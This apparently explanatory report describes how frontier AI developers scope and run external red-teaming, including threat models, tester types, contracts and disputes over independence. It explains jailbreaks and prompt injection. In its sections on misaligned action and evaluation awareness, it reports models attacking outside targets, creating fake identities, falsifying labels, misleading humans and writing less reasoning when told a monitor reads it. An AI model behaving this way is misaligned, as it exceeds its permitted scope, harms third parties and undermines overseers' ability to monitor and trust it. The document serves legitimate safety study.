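# External red-teaming of frontier AI models before deployment: scope, tester hours and priority topics

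## What external red-teaming is and where it sits before a release

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a product built on one, by people outside the company that developed it. The testers look for failures such as answers to requests the model should have refused, safeguards that fail under attack, and actions nobody asked for. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use it alongside attacks by their own staff, mostly before a release, when they can still fix the problems testers find.

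The term "red teaming" comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attacker to test a system's defences. AI developers have broadened the term considerably. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses it for any structured probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly broadly in its glossary, including limitations and potential for misuse as well as vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an internal red team that, according to its page *Frontier Red Team*, mainly works to find out what AI systems can do. OpenAI now uses the term more narrowly, for stress-testing particular safeguards.

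Readers learn very little from a sentence like "external experts red-teamed the model" unless they also know what the experts attacked and what they wanted to learn. The narrow sense of the term is more useful because it separates the question of what a model can do from the question of whether its protections hold, and the two need different set-ups.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train and adjust it. A finding applies to the checkpoint the testers had, which may differ from the one customers get.

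The safeguard stack is everything that limits misuse: the model's trained refusals, classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), monitors that look for patterns of abuse, action against offending accounts, and restricted access to the most sensitive abilities. A test can cover the whole stack or a single layer. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, come from the main model without its production safeguards, so they measure only the model's trained refusals.

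A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Prompt injection instead targets how a model prioritizes instructions from different sources. In the direct form, a user tries to override the instructions of the developer or the system. In the indirect form, the user is the victim. An attacker places instructions in a web page, an email or other outside content, and an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) reads them while doing a job for the user.

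A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without human direction. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, then required safeguards even for use inside the company. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers can change it after release. OpenAI published Astra's on 3 September 2026 and amended it on three later dates that month.

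### Capability tests, expert probing, method reviews and bounties

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with safeguards removed. When red-teamers test safeguards, a refusal shows that the safeguard worked, but in a capability evaluation it makes the sample unusable, because the model might have been able to do the task. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) to report how many samples were unusable because of refusals.

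For the same reason, evaluators often ask for an altered model, such as a helpful-only version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The independent evaluator METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for an assessment built around software tasks. OpenAI (2026) also warns that some outside cyber evaluations run with lowered safeguards and do not show how the public product ordinarily behaves. An alarming capability score therefore does not prove that a member of the public could get the same help. Someone who got past the refusals might also find capabilities that a high refusal rate does not reveal.

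Government testers make much the same distinction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including Kenya and the United States. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals mainly with capability tests and excludes red-teaming. It also treats two other kinds of testing as separate: propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with an alternative such as an internet search.

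In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI describes three forms of third-party assessment: independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. It lists structured red-teaming as a separate activity.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to study an open-ended question about a frontier capability. For GPT-5, the questions included long-running autonomy, scheming, the feasibility of laboratory plans and offensive cybersecurity. The cyber and biology teams tested the model with and without its mitigations. Several other teams could read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) to look for signs that it was hiding something.

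Expert probing relies more on judgement than on a test suite. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and had them work from start to finish through biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts then scored how much the answers would help someone like themselves and how much they would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to competent work. OpenAI does not count this as red-teaming because the panel did not need to get past any safeguards.

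That boundary is recent, though. A year earlier, in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) counted very similar work as red-teaming, including scientists' assessments of how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The same exercise is therefore likely to appear under different names in system cards from different years.

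Methodology review is the furthest from an attack, because the reviewers examine how the developer tested and run few or no tests themselves. OpenAI's example is gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Ordinary safeguards offer little protection for such a model, since OpenAI has no account to ban and a downloader can retrain the model to stop refusing. The main question was whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the "High" level in biology or cyber under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

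OpenAI did that fine-tuning itself, to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and skill to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to check its work. Over several weeks it shared records of the evaluation runs and details of the fine-tuning method, and it collected structured recommendations. Some of these changed the final fine-tuning process, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The favourable account of how the review went is OpenAI's own. A review like this can expose a weak method or a gap in the evidence, but it is much less likely to expose a danger that the developer's own runs missed.

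In a newer arrangement, outside reviewers work on site at the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will place staff with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its part as six weeks on site, studying how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task). This is close to methodology review with better access, though how much better is disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied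 that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In a commissioned campaign, the developer picks the testers, the topics and the version of the model. Bug bounties and public contests don't give the developer the same control over who takes part, and a bounty stays open to anyone. One developer, answering a questionnaire in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, describes its bounty programme as the channel through which good-faith security researchers may red-team its systems. The security company Gray Swan runs contests across several developers' models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for the latest one. Contest results can also be used in pre-release work. When Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra for indirect prompt injection, it used 1,810 curated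 attacks from its own arena rounds earlier in the year.

### From threat model to release decision

Ahmad and colleagues use "campaign" to mean a scoped effort to test one model, system or problem area. It starts with a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and which dangers deserve attention first. The developer's internal team writes the first version because it has seen the early test results and knows where to expect new abilities. Ideally, each area gets a starting hypothesis that states the risk, who or what would cause it, and who would be harmed. Outside experts later refine or expand the list of dangers, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

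The priority topics determine who is chosen for the red team. OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but for DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias, which call for different testers. The internal team then decides which checkpoints the testers will see. An early checkpoint without mitigations shows the underlying risk, though the findings may be out of date by launch, while a later one shows whether the mitigations work. The internal team also supplies the interface and instructions, and tells testers how to record each finding, usually with the prompt and response, a category, a severity level and the reasoning behind it.

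Then the testing starts, and several groups share it:

- The internal team keeps attacking throughout, much of the time with automated tools. For Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and launched new rounds with its latest attacker models.
- Individual experts bring knowledge the developer lacks, such as medicine, law or the politics of a region.
- Private firms bring practised attackers and tooling, as Gray Swan did for prompt injection.
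- Government institutes test both capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits two of them, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with work on frontier capabilities and biological misuse that led to concrete improvements. AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them.

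Afterwards, the internal team reviews the findings and decides whether each one breaks an existing policy or shows that a policy is missing. Good examples become automated tests. Open-ended red-teaming of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 generate a larger test set from the testers' prompts. Engineers change the model or the layers around it, and someone tests again.

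The developer decides whether to release the model, with outside findings as part of the evidence. Ahmad and colleagues concede that red-teaming needs to be paired with externally set thresholds and with accountability for the risks it uncovers.

In practice, the steps repeat. Microsoft red-teamed GPT-4 in two rounds, using mostly its own staff. In the first, more than 20 specialists explored the raw model without any Microsoft mitigations. In the second, more than 50 attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly sprints. They already had a list of risks from the first round but still found new ones, because many risks depend on the product around the model.

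Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, external evaluations often took place on the final checkpoint shortly before public release. Its main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that model-sharing platform during an evaluation. The problem arose well before a final checkpoint existed, so a test at the end could not have caught it. This argument is strong for dangers that arise inside the company but weaker for misuse by customers, because an attacker will face the finished product with all its safeguards.

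### From offensive text to biology, cyber and agents

Early red-teaming of language models dealt largely with harmful text they might produce. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a chatbot version of its Gopher model, and a third model to score the replies. This produced roughly 500,000 questions that drew offensive responses. The researchers also looked for leaked data and for bias against groups.

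OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since DALL-E 2 in early 2022. It began recruiting for GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually enlisted 41 researchers and industry professionals, whose fields included fairness, education, law, chemistry, nuclear risk, biorisk and cybersecurity. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could call on at different stages of development, rather than selecting new testers before each major launch. Members could commit as little as five hours a year. A US executive order of the same year defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers.

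The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues followed in November 2024 and set out four purposes:

- **Finding new risks.** Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode caught the model unintentionally imitating the user's own voice.
- **Stress-testing mitigations.** Testers of the DALL-E systems found a class of visual stand-ins that slipped past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI reinforced those defences before deployment.
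- **Adding domain expertise.** Some risks are invisible to anyone without the relevant training or local knowledge.
- **Independent assessment.** Outside judgement reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

The last purpose is the hardest to fully achieve when the developer selects the testers, offers to pay them and approves what they publish.

By then the priorities had begun to shift. In 2023 Anthropic had biosecurity experts probe its model for six months. It reasoned that a model has to be precise and reliable across a whole series of tasks, not just give one worrying answer, to raise the risk of a weapon substantially, and that only a specialist can tell whether it is. OpenAI's 2024 campaign for o1 covered jailbreaks, real-world attack planning, the natural sciences and AI research. The opening pages of the 2026 Astra card are mainly about cyber capability, jailbreaks, misaligned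 behaviour and prompt injection, though tests for hate and self-harm still appear further down.

Agents have changed the tester's job as well as the topics. Anyone could read a Gopher reply and see that it was offensive. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the data company Scale AI (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), recommends running the model as a coding agent that writes and executes programs, then having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. The guide also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

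## Choosing the risk areas to test

Outside experts have too few hours to test everything users could ask a frontier model, so the developer uses a threat model to choose what to test. A threat model describes an actor, such as a lone amateur or a state programme, and the steps that actor would take from intention to harm. The developer identifies the bottleneck, the step at which the actor would most likely fail, and asks what help a model could give there beyond what a search engine or a textbook already gives. It then lists the types of request that testers should try to get answered.

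Working in this order keeps testers away from questions that only sound dangerous. A model that recites a fact about a pathogen provides little help if the hard part is the laboratory work. The order also brings in steps of an attack that a subject specialist might overlook, such as buying materials or staying unnoticed, because they have little to do with the science.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

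In the Astra card, OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risk at two levels: "High", where a novice tries to produce a known threat, and "Critical", where an expert tries to create a new one. Most of the tests deal with biology because a biological attack could be more severe than a chemical one.

OpenAI hypothesizes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, especially troubleshooting and the knowledge people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Like Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI therefore worries less about a single answer that slips past one safeguard than about tailored help over many steps. The main case to test is then a user who keeps probing, and the relevant defences include account bans as well as refusals. If the hypothesis is wrong, and one good answer is enough for somebody with a little more skill, tests built this way will understate the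 danger.

OpenAI then developed three representative scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different threat actor, and used them to build what it calls a "weaponization lifecycle", against which it tests its safeguards. A lifecycle is more useful than a loose set of alarming questions because testers can see whether the safeguards hold at one stage and fail at another. OpenAI showed the scenarios to selected outsiders for comment. It otherwise keeps them private because the details could help an attacker, so other readers can't judge whether it chose the right three.

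Outsiders also contributed to the threat model much earlier. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes consulting specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism on the threat model, capability tests and usage policies.

Four more scenarios, for the Critical level, are still in development. To help with them, OpenAI held a two-day workshop for 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists. The discussions helped OpenAI define five bottlenecks to watch: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Experts already know how to rescue a failed experiment, so the emphasis shifts towards ideas and designs.

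The capability tests change with it. In one, the model is given laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and must predict the results for others. Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI admits that such levels are difficult to set, and 0.60 is best read as an informed guess.

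The cyber threat model looks at whole operations, because a user can split an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and tools. It has three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit that can spread by itself, aimed at a widely deployed system
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars

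These are outcomes, and nobody can test an outcome by typing it into a chat window. The requests come from the steps underneath.

| | Biology, "High" level | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice | Well-resourced groups and smaller operations |
| Pathway | Persistent probing for knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses | An attack on a hardened system, possibly in fragments |
| Bottleneck | Laboratory skill and troubleshooting | Finding flaws, building reliable exploits, chaining steps, sustaining the intrusion |
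| Help from the model | Repeated, tailored advice across many steps | Less expertise, time, cost or effort |
| Requests to test | Fixing a failed virus experiment, scaling up a restricted process | Large-scale vulnerability research, chained exploit development |

Vetted security researchers get more permissive access to Astra, so the threat model also includes an attacker who takes over a trusted person's account. When priorities conflict, OpenAI prioritizes attacks that work broadly over those that work on one task, but it still includes narrow attacks that would enable a consequential step towards severe harm.

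### GPT-5's priority topics

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 had a shorter list. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site that quotes the card, campaigns involving over 400 external testers and experts prioritized violent attack planning, jailbreaks that reliably evade the safeguards, prompt injections and bioweaponization.

Violent attack planning and bioweaponization are harms, while jailbreaks and prompt injections are methods an attacker can use to cause many different harms. A campaign plan has to combine the two, for example by testing whether a jailbreak that works on questions about weapons also works on questions about pathogens. Someone who reads that a developer tested for jailbreaks should ask which prohibited requests the testers tried to get the model to fulfill.

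Neither cyberattacks nor misaligned action is on that list, although outside evaluators studied both separately. Astra's tests still cover violence. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts includes it alongside biology and cybersecurity, and another set uses long conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically no single message in these conversations reveals what the user intends, so the test writers have to produce whole conversations, not just a list of forbidden questions.

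### When the model is the actor

Misaligned action is the risk that Astra itself, without any malicious user, gains unauthorised access, evades security controls or attacks someone else's live system while working on an ordinary task. OpenAI had two outside organisations test for this before release.

The UK institute AISI built a new test from recent cases of models attacking real open-source software projects. Astra was given a difficult simulated cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool response, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not specify whether internet use was allowed, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included writing malicious code as a contribution to an unrelated project, creating fake identities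 to deceive the developers, and making legitimate contributions first to win their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

That drop is good news for operators who write careful instructions, but many don't. Astra also noticed the boundary. In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning discussed the scope of the exercise every time, and it often went ahead anyway. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages (27%).

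OpenAI's own test of a related risk had found no problem with Astra. OpenAI planted a vulnerable service next to some extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether the model would attack the service instead of its assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that two planted services were limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result suggests it was right. In a second set of tests, AISI had Astra help with AI safety research inside a simulated company and found no sabotage.

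Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran six test environments on a near-final version of Astra over three days. In one, the model had to label data while doing research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also ran 20,000 controls in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and found no false labels. At the earlier rate there would have been about 34, so the explanation probably changed the model's behaviour. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction.

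### How suspicion of a test weakens the result

Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates on the labelling task as substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, even though the improvement over Sol looks very large. One reason is the short testing window. The other is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. At the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, Astra's written reasoning expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

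A misalignment test only works if the model behaves as it would outside the test. If the model picks up signs that it is being tested, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and a clean result then means little. It may also act carelessly because it treats the scenario as fake, which can make a bad result less alarming. OpenAI suggests treating affected tests much like tests whose questions leaked into the training data.

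The AISI result has the second problem. Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, the 12% is much weaker evidence about real systems. But AISI gives a good reason to remain concerned. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions. A model that mistakes a real network for an exercise can do damage whatever its motives. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI released Astra.

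When a model may suspect it is being tested, one partial remedy is to set aside the runs in which it says so and check whether the finding holds. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools and counted 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the runs, and Sol's in 2.8%. Without those runs, Astra still had about 57% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain the difference.

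Testers can also measure how realistic the test is. OpenAI gave another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, that figure would be 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing.

Both remedies are limited because testers can count only the suspicion a model writes down. The problem is getting worse, as Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had. When AISI told the models to follow a constraint in their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted service and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none at all in some of its successful attacks. So a model may have suspected a test even in a run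 where it stated no suspicion.

Testing for misaligned action therefore requires realistic environments and access to the model's reasoning. Apollo lacked this access for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

### How the lists differ between developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers. These policies set out the severe risks each developer tracks, so they shape the choice of red-teaming topics but don't list them all. Nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four risk areas, mostly from among cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. OpenAI, unusually, splits loss of control into parts, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming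 in tests.

The omissions are harder to understand than the overlaps. Reviewers at SaferAI gave only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, scores above 10% for explaining why they leave a risk out. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. But neither shows which criterion each excluded risk fails.

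Cohere explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as autonomy and self-replication, because it considers the research on how such harms would come about too immature. Others can check that reasoning, but it has become less convincing for autonomy, given what AISI saw Astra do in a simulation.

The most useful policies for choosing test topics describe a pathway to harm. Meta's includes a scenario in which AI automates the compromise of a well-protected corporate network from end to end, along with the abilities a model would need to do this. xAI's breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Most of the others only name a risk area.

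### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

All of these lists emphasize catastrophic risks, which makes sense for a policy about severe harm. It is less clear that outside testers should divide their hours the same way, because self-harm, harm to minors, bias and failures in less-used languages affect people in ordinary use, even without an attacker.

The best argument for concentrating on catastrophic risks is that society may not get a second chance. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and similar industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that a large or irreversible AI harm would leave little room for this. Everyday harms leave records that developers can learn from. OpenAI builds many of its tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It also runs simulated users through long exchanges about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm,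 and checks every reply. It has separate tests for users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders and dangerous challenges. There is no comparable stock of real conversations about engineering a pandemic, and few people are qualified to judge one, so a virologist is more useful testing for biological risks than for bias.

One argument for prioritizing harms to individual users is that they are more likely than catastrophic misuse. Catastrophic misuse requires a rare kind of person to succeed at many steps, whereas a model can harm a teenager in crisis through conversation alone. Policies written around severe events can also easily miss harms that affect one person at a time. OpenAI's policy, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

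Developers' records also have systematic gaps. A job applicant who gets a biased assessment seldom sees the one a different applicant would have received, so has nothing to report. A bad answer in a language that few of the developer's staff can read is less likely to become a test case. Outside testers with the right background can find both kinds of failure. The 2023 US executive order that Ahmad and colleagues quote listed discriminatory outputs among the flaws red-teaming should look for.

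Rare specialists and models with their safeguards removed are better used to test for catastrophic risks, but other testers' time need not go to those risks first. If the remaining hours are short, bias and less-used languages should probably come before self-harm in English, because the developer can already learn a good deal about the latter from its own data and much less about the other two.

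### Keeping some hours open-ended

Directed testing lets the developer combine testers' results and compare one model with the next, because everyone attacks the same thing. The four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards, for example, were asked to find jailbreaks that unlock blocked behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. A brief like that gives a clear answer to one question, but it doesn't cover unrelated problems a tester might find.

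The misalignment tests were added in response to things that had already gone wrong. OpenAI built the planted-service test after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI based its test on attacks that models had already made. OpenAI's work on unwanted communication between agents also draws on the Hugging Face incident. In one such test, an agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. None of these topics was among the GPT-5 priorities a year before. Open-ended hours give testers a chance to find the next problem before it does as much damage.

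Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve developers' policies for a process, such as open-ended red-teaming, that would uncover kinds of risk nobody had listed. No developer scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for emerging ones, but none of the three commits to a process for finding them. None of the twelve developers commits to using red-team findings to update its risk models, so a newly discovered risk might never change the next campaign's topics.

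These scores cover only what the policies contain, so actual practice may be better. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it. Still, companies can easily cut work that no policy requires when a launch date is close.

Open-ended testing hours are most useful early, while the list of topics can still change, as in Microsoft's first round on GPT-4. Testers need a way to report something that fits no category, and someone at the developer needs the authority to turn such a report into a new topic. Meta's written policy comes closest to this, with a commitment to design new assessments when threat modelling with experts identifies a new scenario. However, the process starts only once a model can enable a threat scenario from end to end, and Stelling and colleagues warn that harmful abilities below that level could go unnoticed.

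## Choosing, contracting and briefing the testers

The topics determine which skills a developer needs, but several kinds of tester may offer the same skill. These testers differ in cost, in what they tend to overlook and in what they may publish afterwards, so large campaigns usually combine them.

| Tester | Finds best | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Old flaws that return, and flaws that take months of attempts | Permanent staff | Shares the developer's assumptions and reports to its managers |
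| Individual domain expert | Dangerous answers that only a specialist would recognise | Fees, plus staff time to support each person | Few hours, often little practice at breaking safeguards |
| Private red-teaming firm | Jailbreaks and technical weaknesses | Fees, sometimes costly test material | Wants the developer's next contract |
| Government institute | Risks to national security | Public money | Open to political pressure |
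| Business partner | Failures in a real product | Often part of a wider commercial deal | May gain from the launch |
| Open competition | Many different attacks on one target | Prizes and judging | Hard to combine with secret models or hazardous material |

Outside testers are useful even where the internal team is strong. People who built a safeguard may overlook ways it could fail because they know how it is supposed to work. In a project published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* also lists a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, with a similar outcome.

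Individual experts need a lot of support. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, which describes OpenAI's practice in autumn 2024, quotes a tester who received five or six versions of GPT-4o in three months, with specific functions to test in each. A GPT-4 tester described the OpenAI staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". A developer that recruits dozens of specialists also needs people to answer their questions and read their reports.

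Firms bring their own tools, but cyber tests can be unexpectedly expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark. It would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

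A business partner knows how people will use the model, as Microsoft did when it tested Bing Chat. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives a similar reason for choosing the consultancy Accenture to red-team models and test safeguards. Accenture has seen how businesses and governments use AI because it helps them deploy it, but it also benefits when they buy more AI.

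### Internal and outsourced teams in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. Five were internal red-teamers, two worked for outsourcing firms and three were engineers who red-teamed alongside their main jobs. The others were five university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert. More than half had less than a year's experience.

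The two outsourced testers saw themselves mainly as stand-ins for hackers, looking for technical flaws in someone else's system. Those at technology companies described a broader job that included how users react, though in practice the job could be very narrow. One internal tester at a major social media platform worked on a team of four who each monitored an assigned set of keywords and discussed only those keywords.

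In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the fixes. This saves time because someone who understands an attack can often suggest a fix, but it may also encourage testers to look for problems they know how to solve.

Working for an outside firm did not protect testers from interference by managers. One outsourced tester's team produced fake reports of weather disasters, which the leaders at first thought might attract attention on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. The tester said they "want the blue team," meaning the defenders, "to win."

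Few of the testers used research on real users. When interviewers asked whom they were protecting, their answers ranged from teenagers to gullible people to customers of the company's own shopping platform. One outsourcing firm recruits particularly aggressive users to attack systems alongside its professionals. Other developers could copy this fairly cheaply, but they would learn more about determined attackers than about vulnerable users.

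Two outsourced testers are too few to represent an industry, and Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through earlier ones. The finding about pressure from managers seems the most likely to hold elsewhere, because any company with a launch date has a reason to want the attacks to fail.

### What the contract covers

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that assess models before release. OpenAI treats red-teaming as separate from these assessments, so a red-teamer's contract may differ, but the excerpts cover the questions any tester will face.

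OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either as money or as subsidised use of its models, and some decline it. It says that no payment depends on the results. The published terms include no rates.

**Confidentiality.** Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers what OpenAI tells them, their own work product and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so they may not be free to reveal what they agreed to. The agreement exempts information that is already public or that they already had. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

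A tester needs internal rules to keep its promises of confidentiality. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

**Ownership.** Under some contracts, the tester keeps the right to use its findings for research and teaching. Under others, OpenAI licenses that right back to the tester, which implies that OpenAI owns the work. Both allow only non-commercial use, a restriction that matters little to a university but a great deal to a security firm that hopes to sell tests based on a jailbreak it discovered.

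The tester must submit any publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause gives it more power than that, because the excerpt doesn't limit the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for a reply.

Outputs from a model are confidential if that version is not public on the date the tester wants to publish. If a tester finds a serious flaw in a checkpoint before launch and OpenAI releases a different one, the finding stays confidential. Another excerpt, which uses different terms and probably comes from a different contract, exempts non-commercial research based on the publicly available version. Under that clause, the tester could repeat the attack on the released model and publish the result. Testers should ask for a clause like this, a deadline for the review, and the right to disclose that the developer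 removed something.

OpenAI cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after it reviewed them. These reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but outsiders cannot tell how many reports it held back.

### The dispute over independence

Testing before release depends largely on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing windows and limited access result from the same problem.

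Developers reply that pay never depends on results and that reviewing publications protects secrets and accuracy. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 gives some support to the point about secrets. METR examined five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that disclosing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, but it had a reservation about one passage.

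The point about pay doesn't answer Chan's criticism, because a fixed fee removes one reason to soften a report but the tester may still want to be invited to test the next model. METR has this problem even without a fee. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free model access. It can afford this policy because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

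METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how METR's relationships with AI companies affected it. The report assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four had the right to approve it. But METR says that, to keep good working relationships, it let companies withdraw silently before they approved the use of their non-public information, and contested redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. METR stands by its conclusions, though it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

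Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure is more worrying, because a company could have left after seeing bad results and readers would never have known that it took part.

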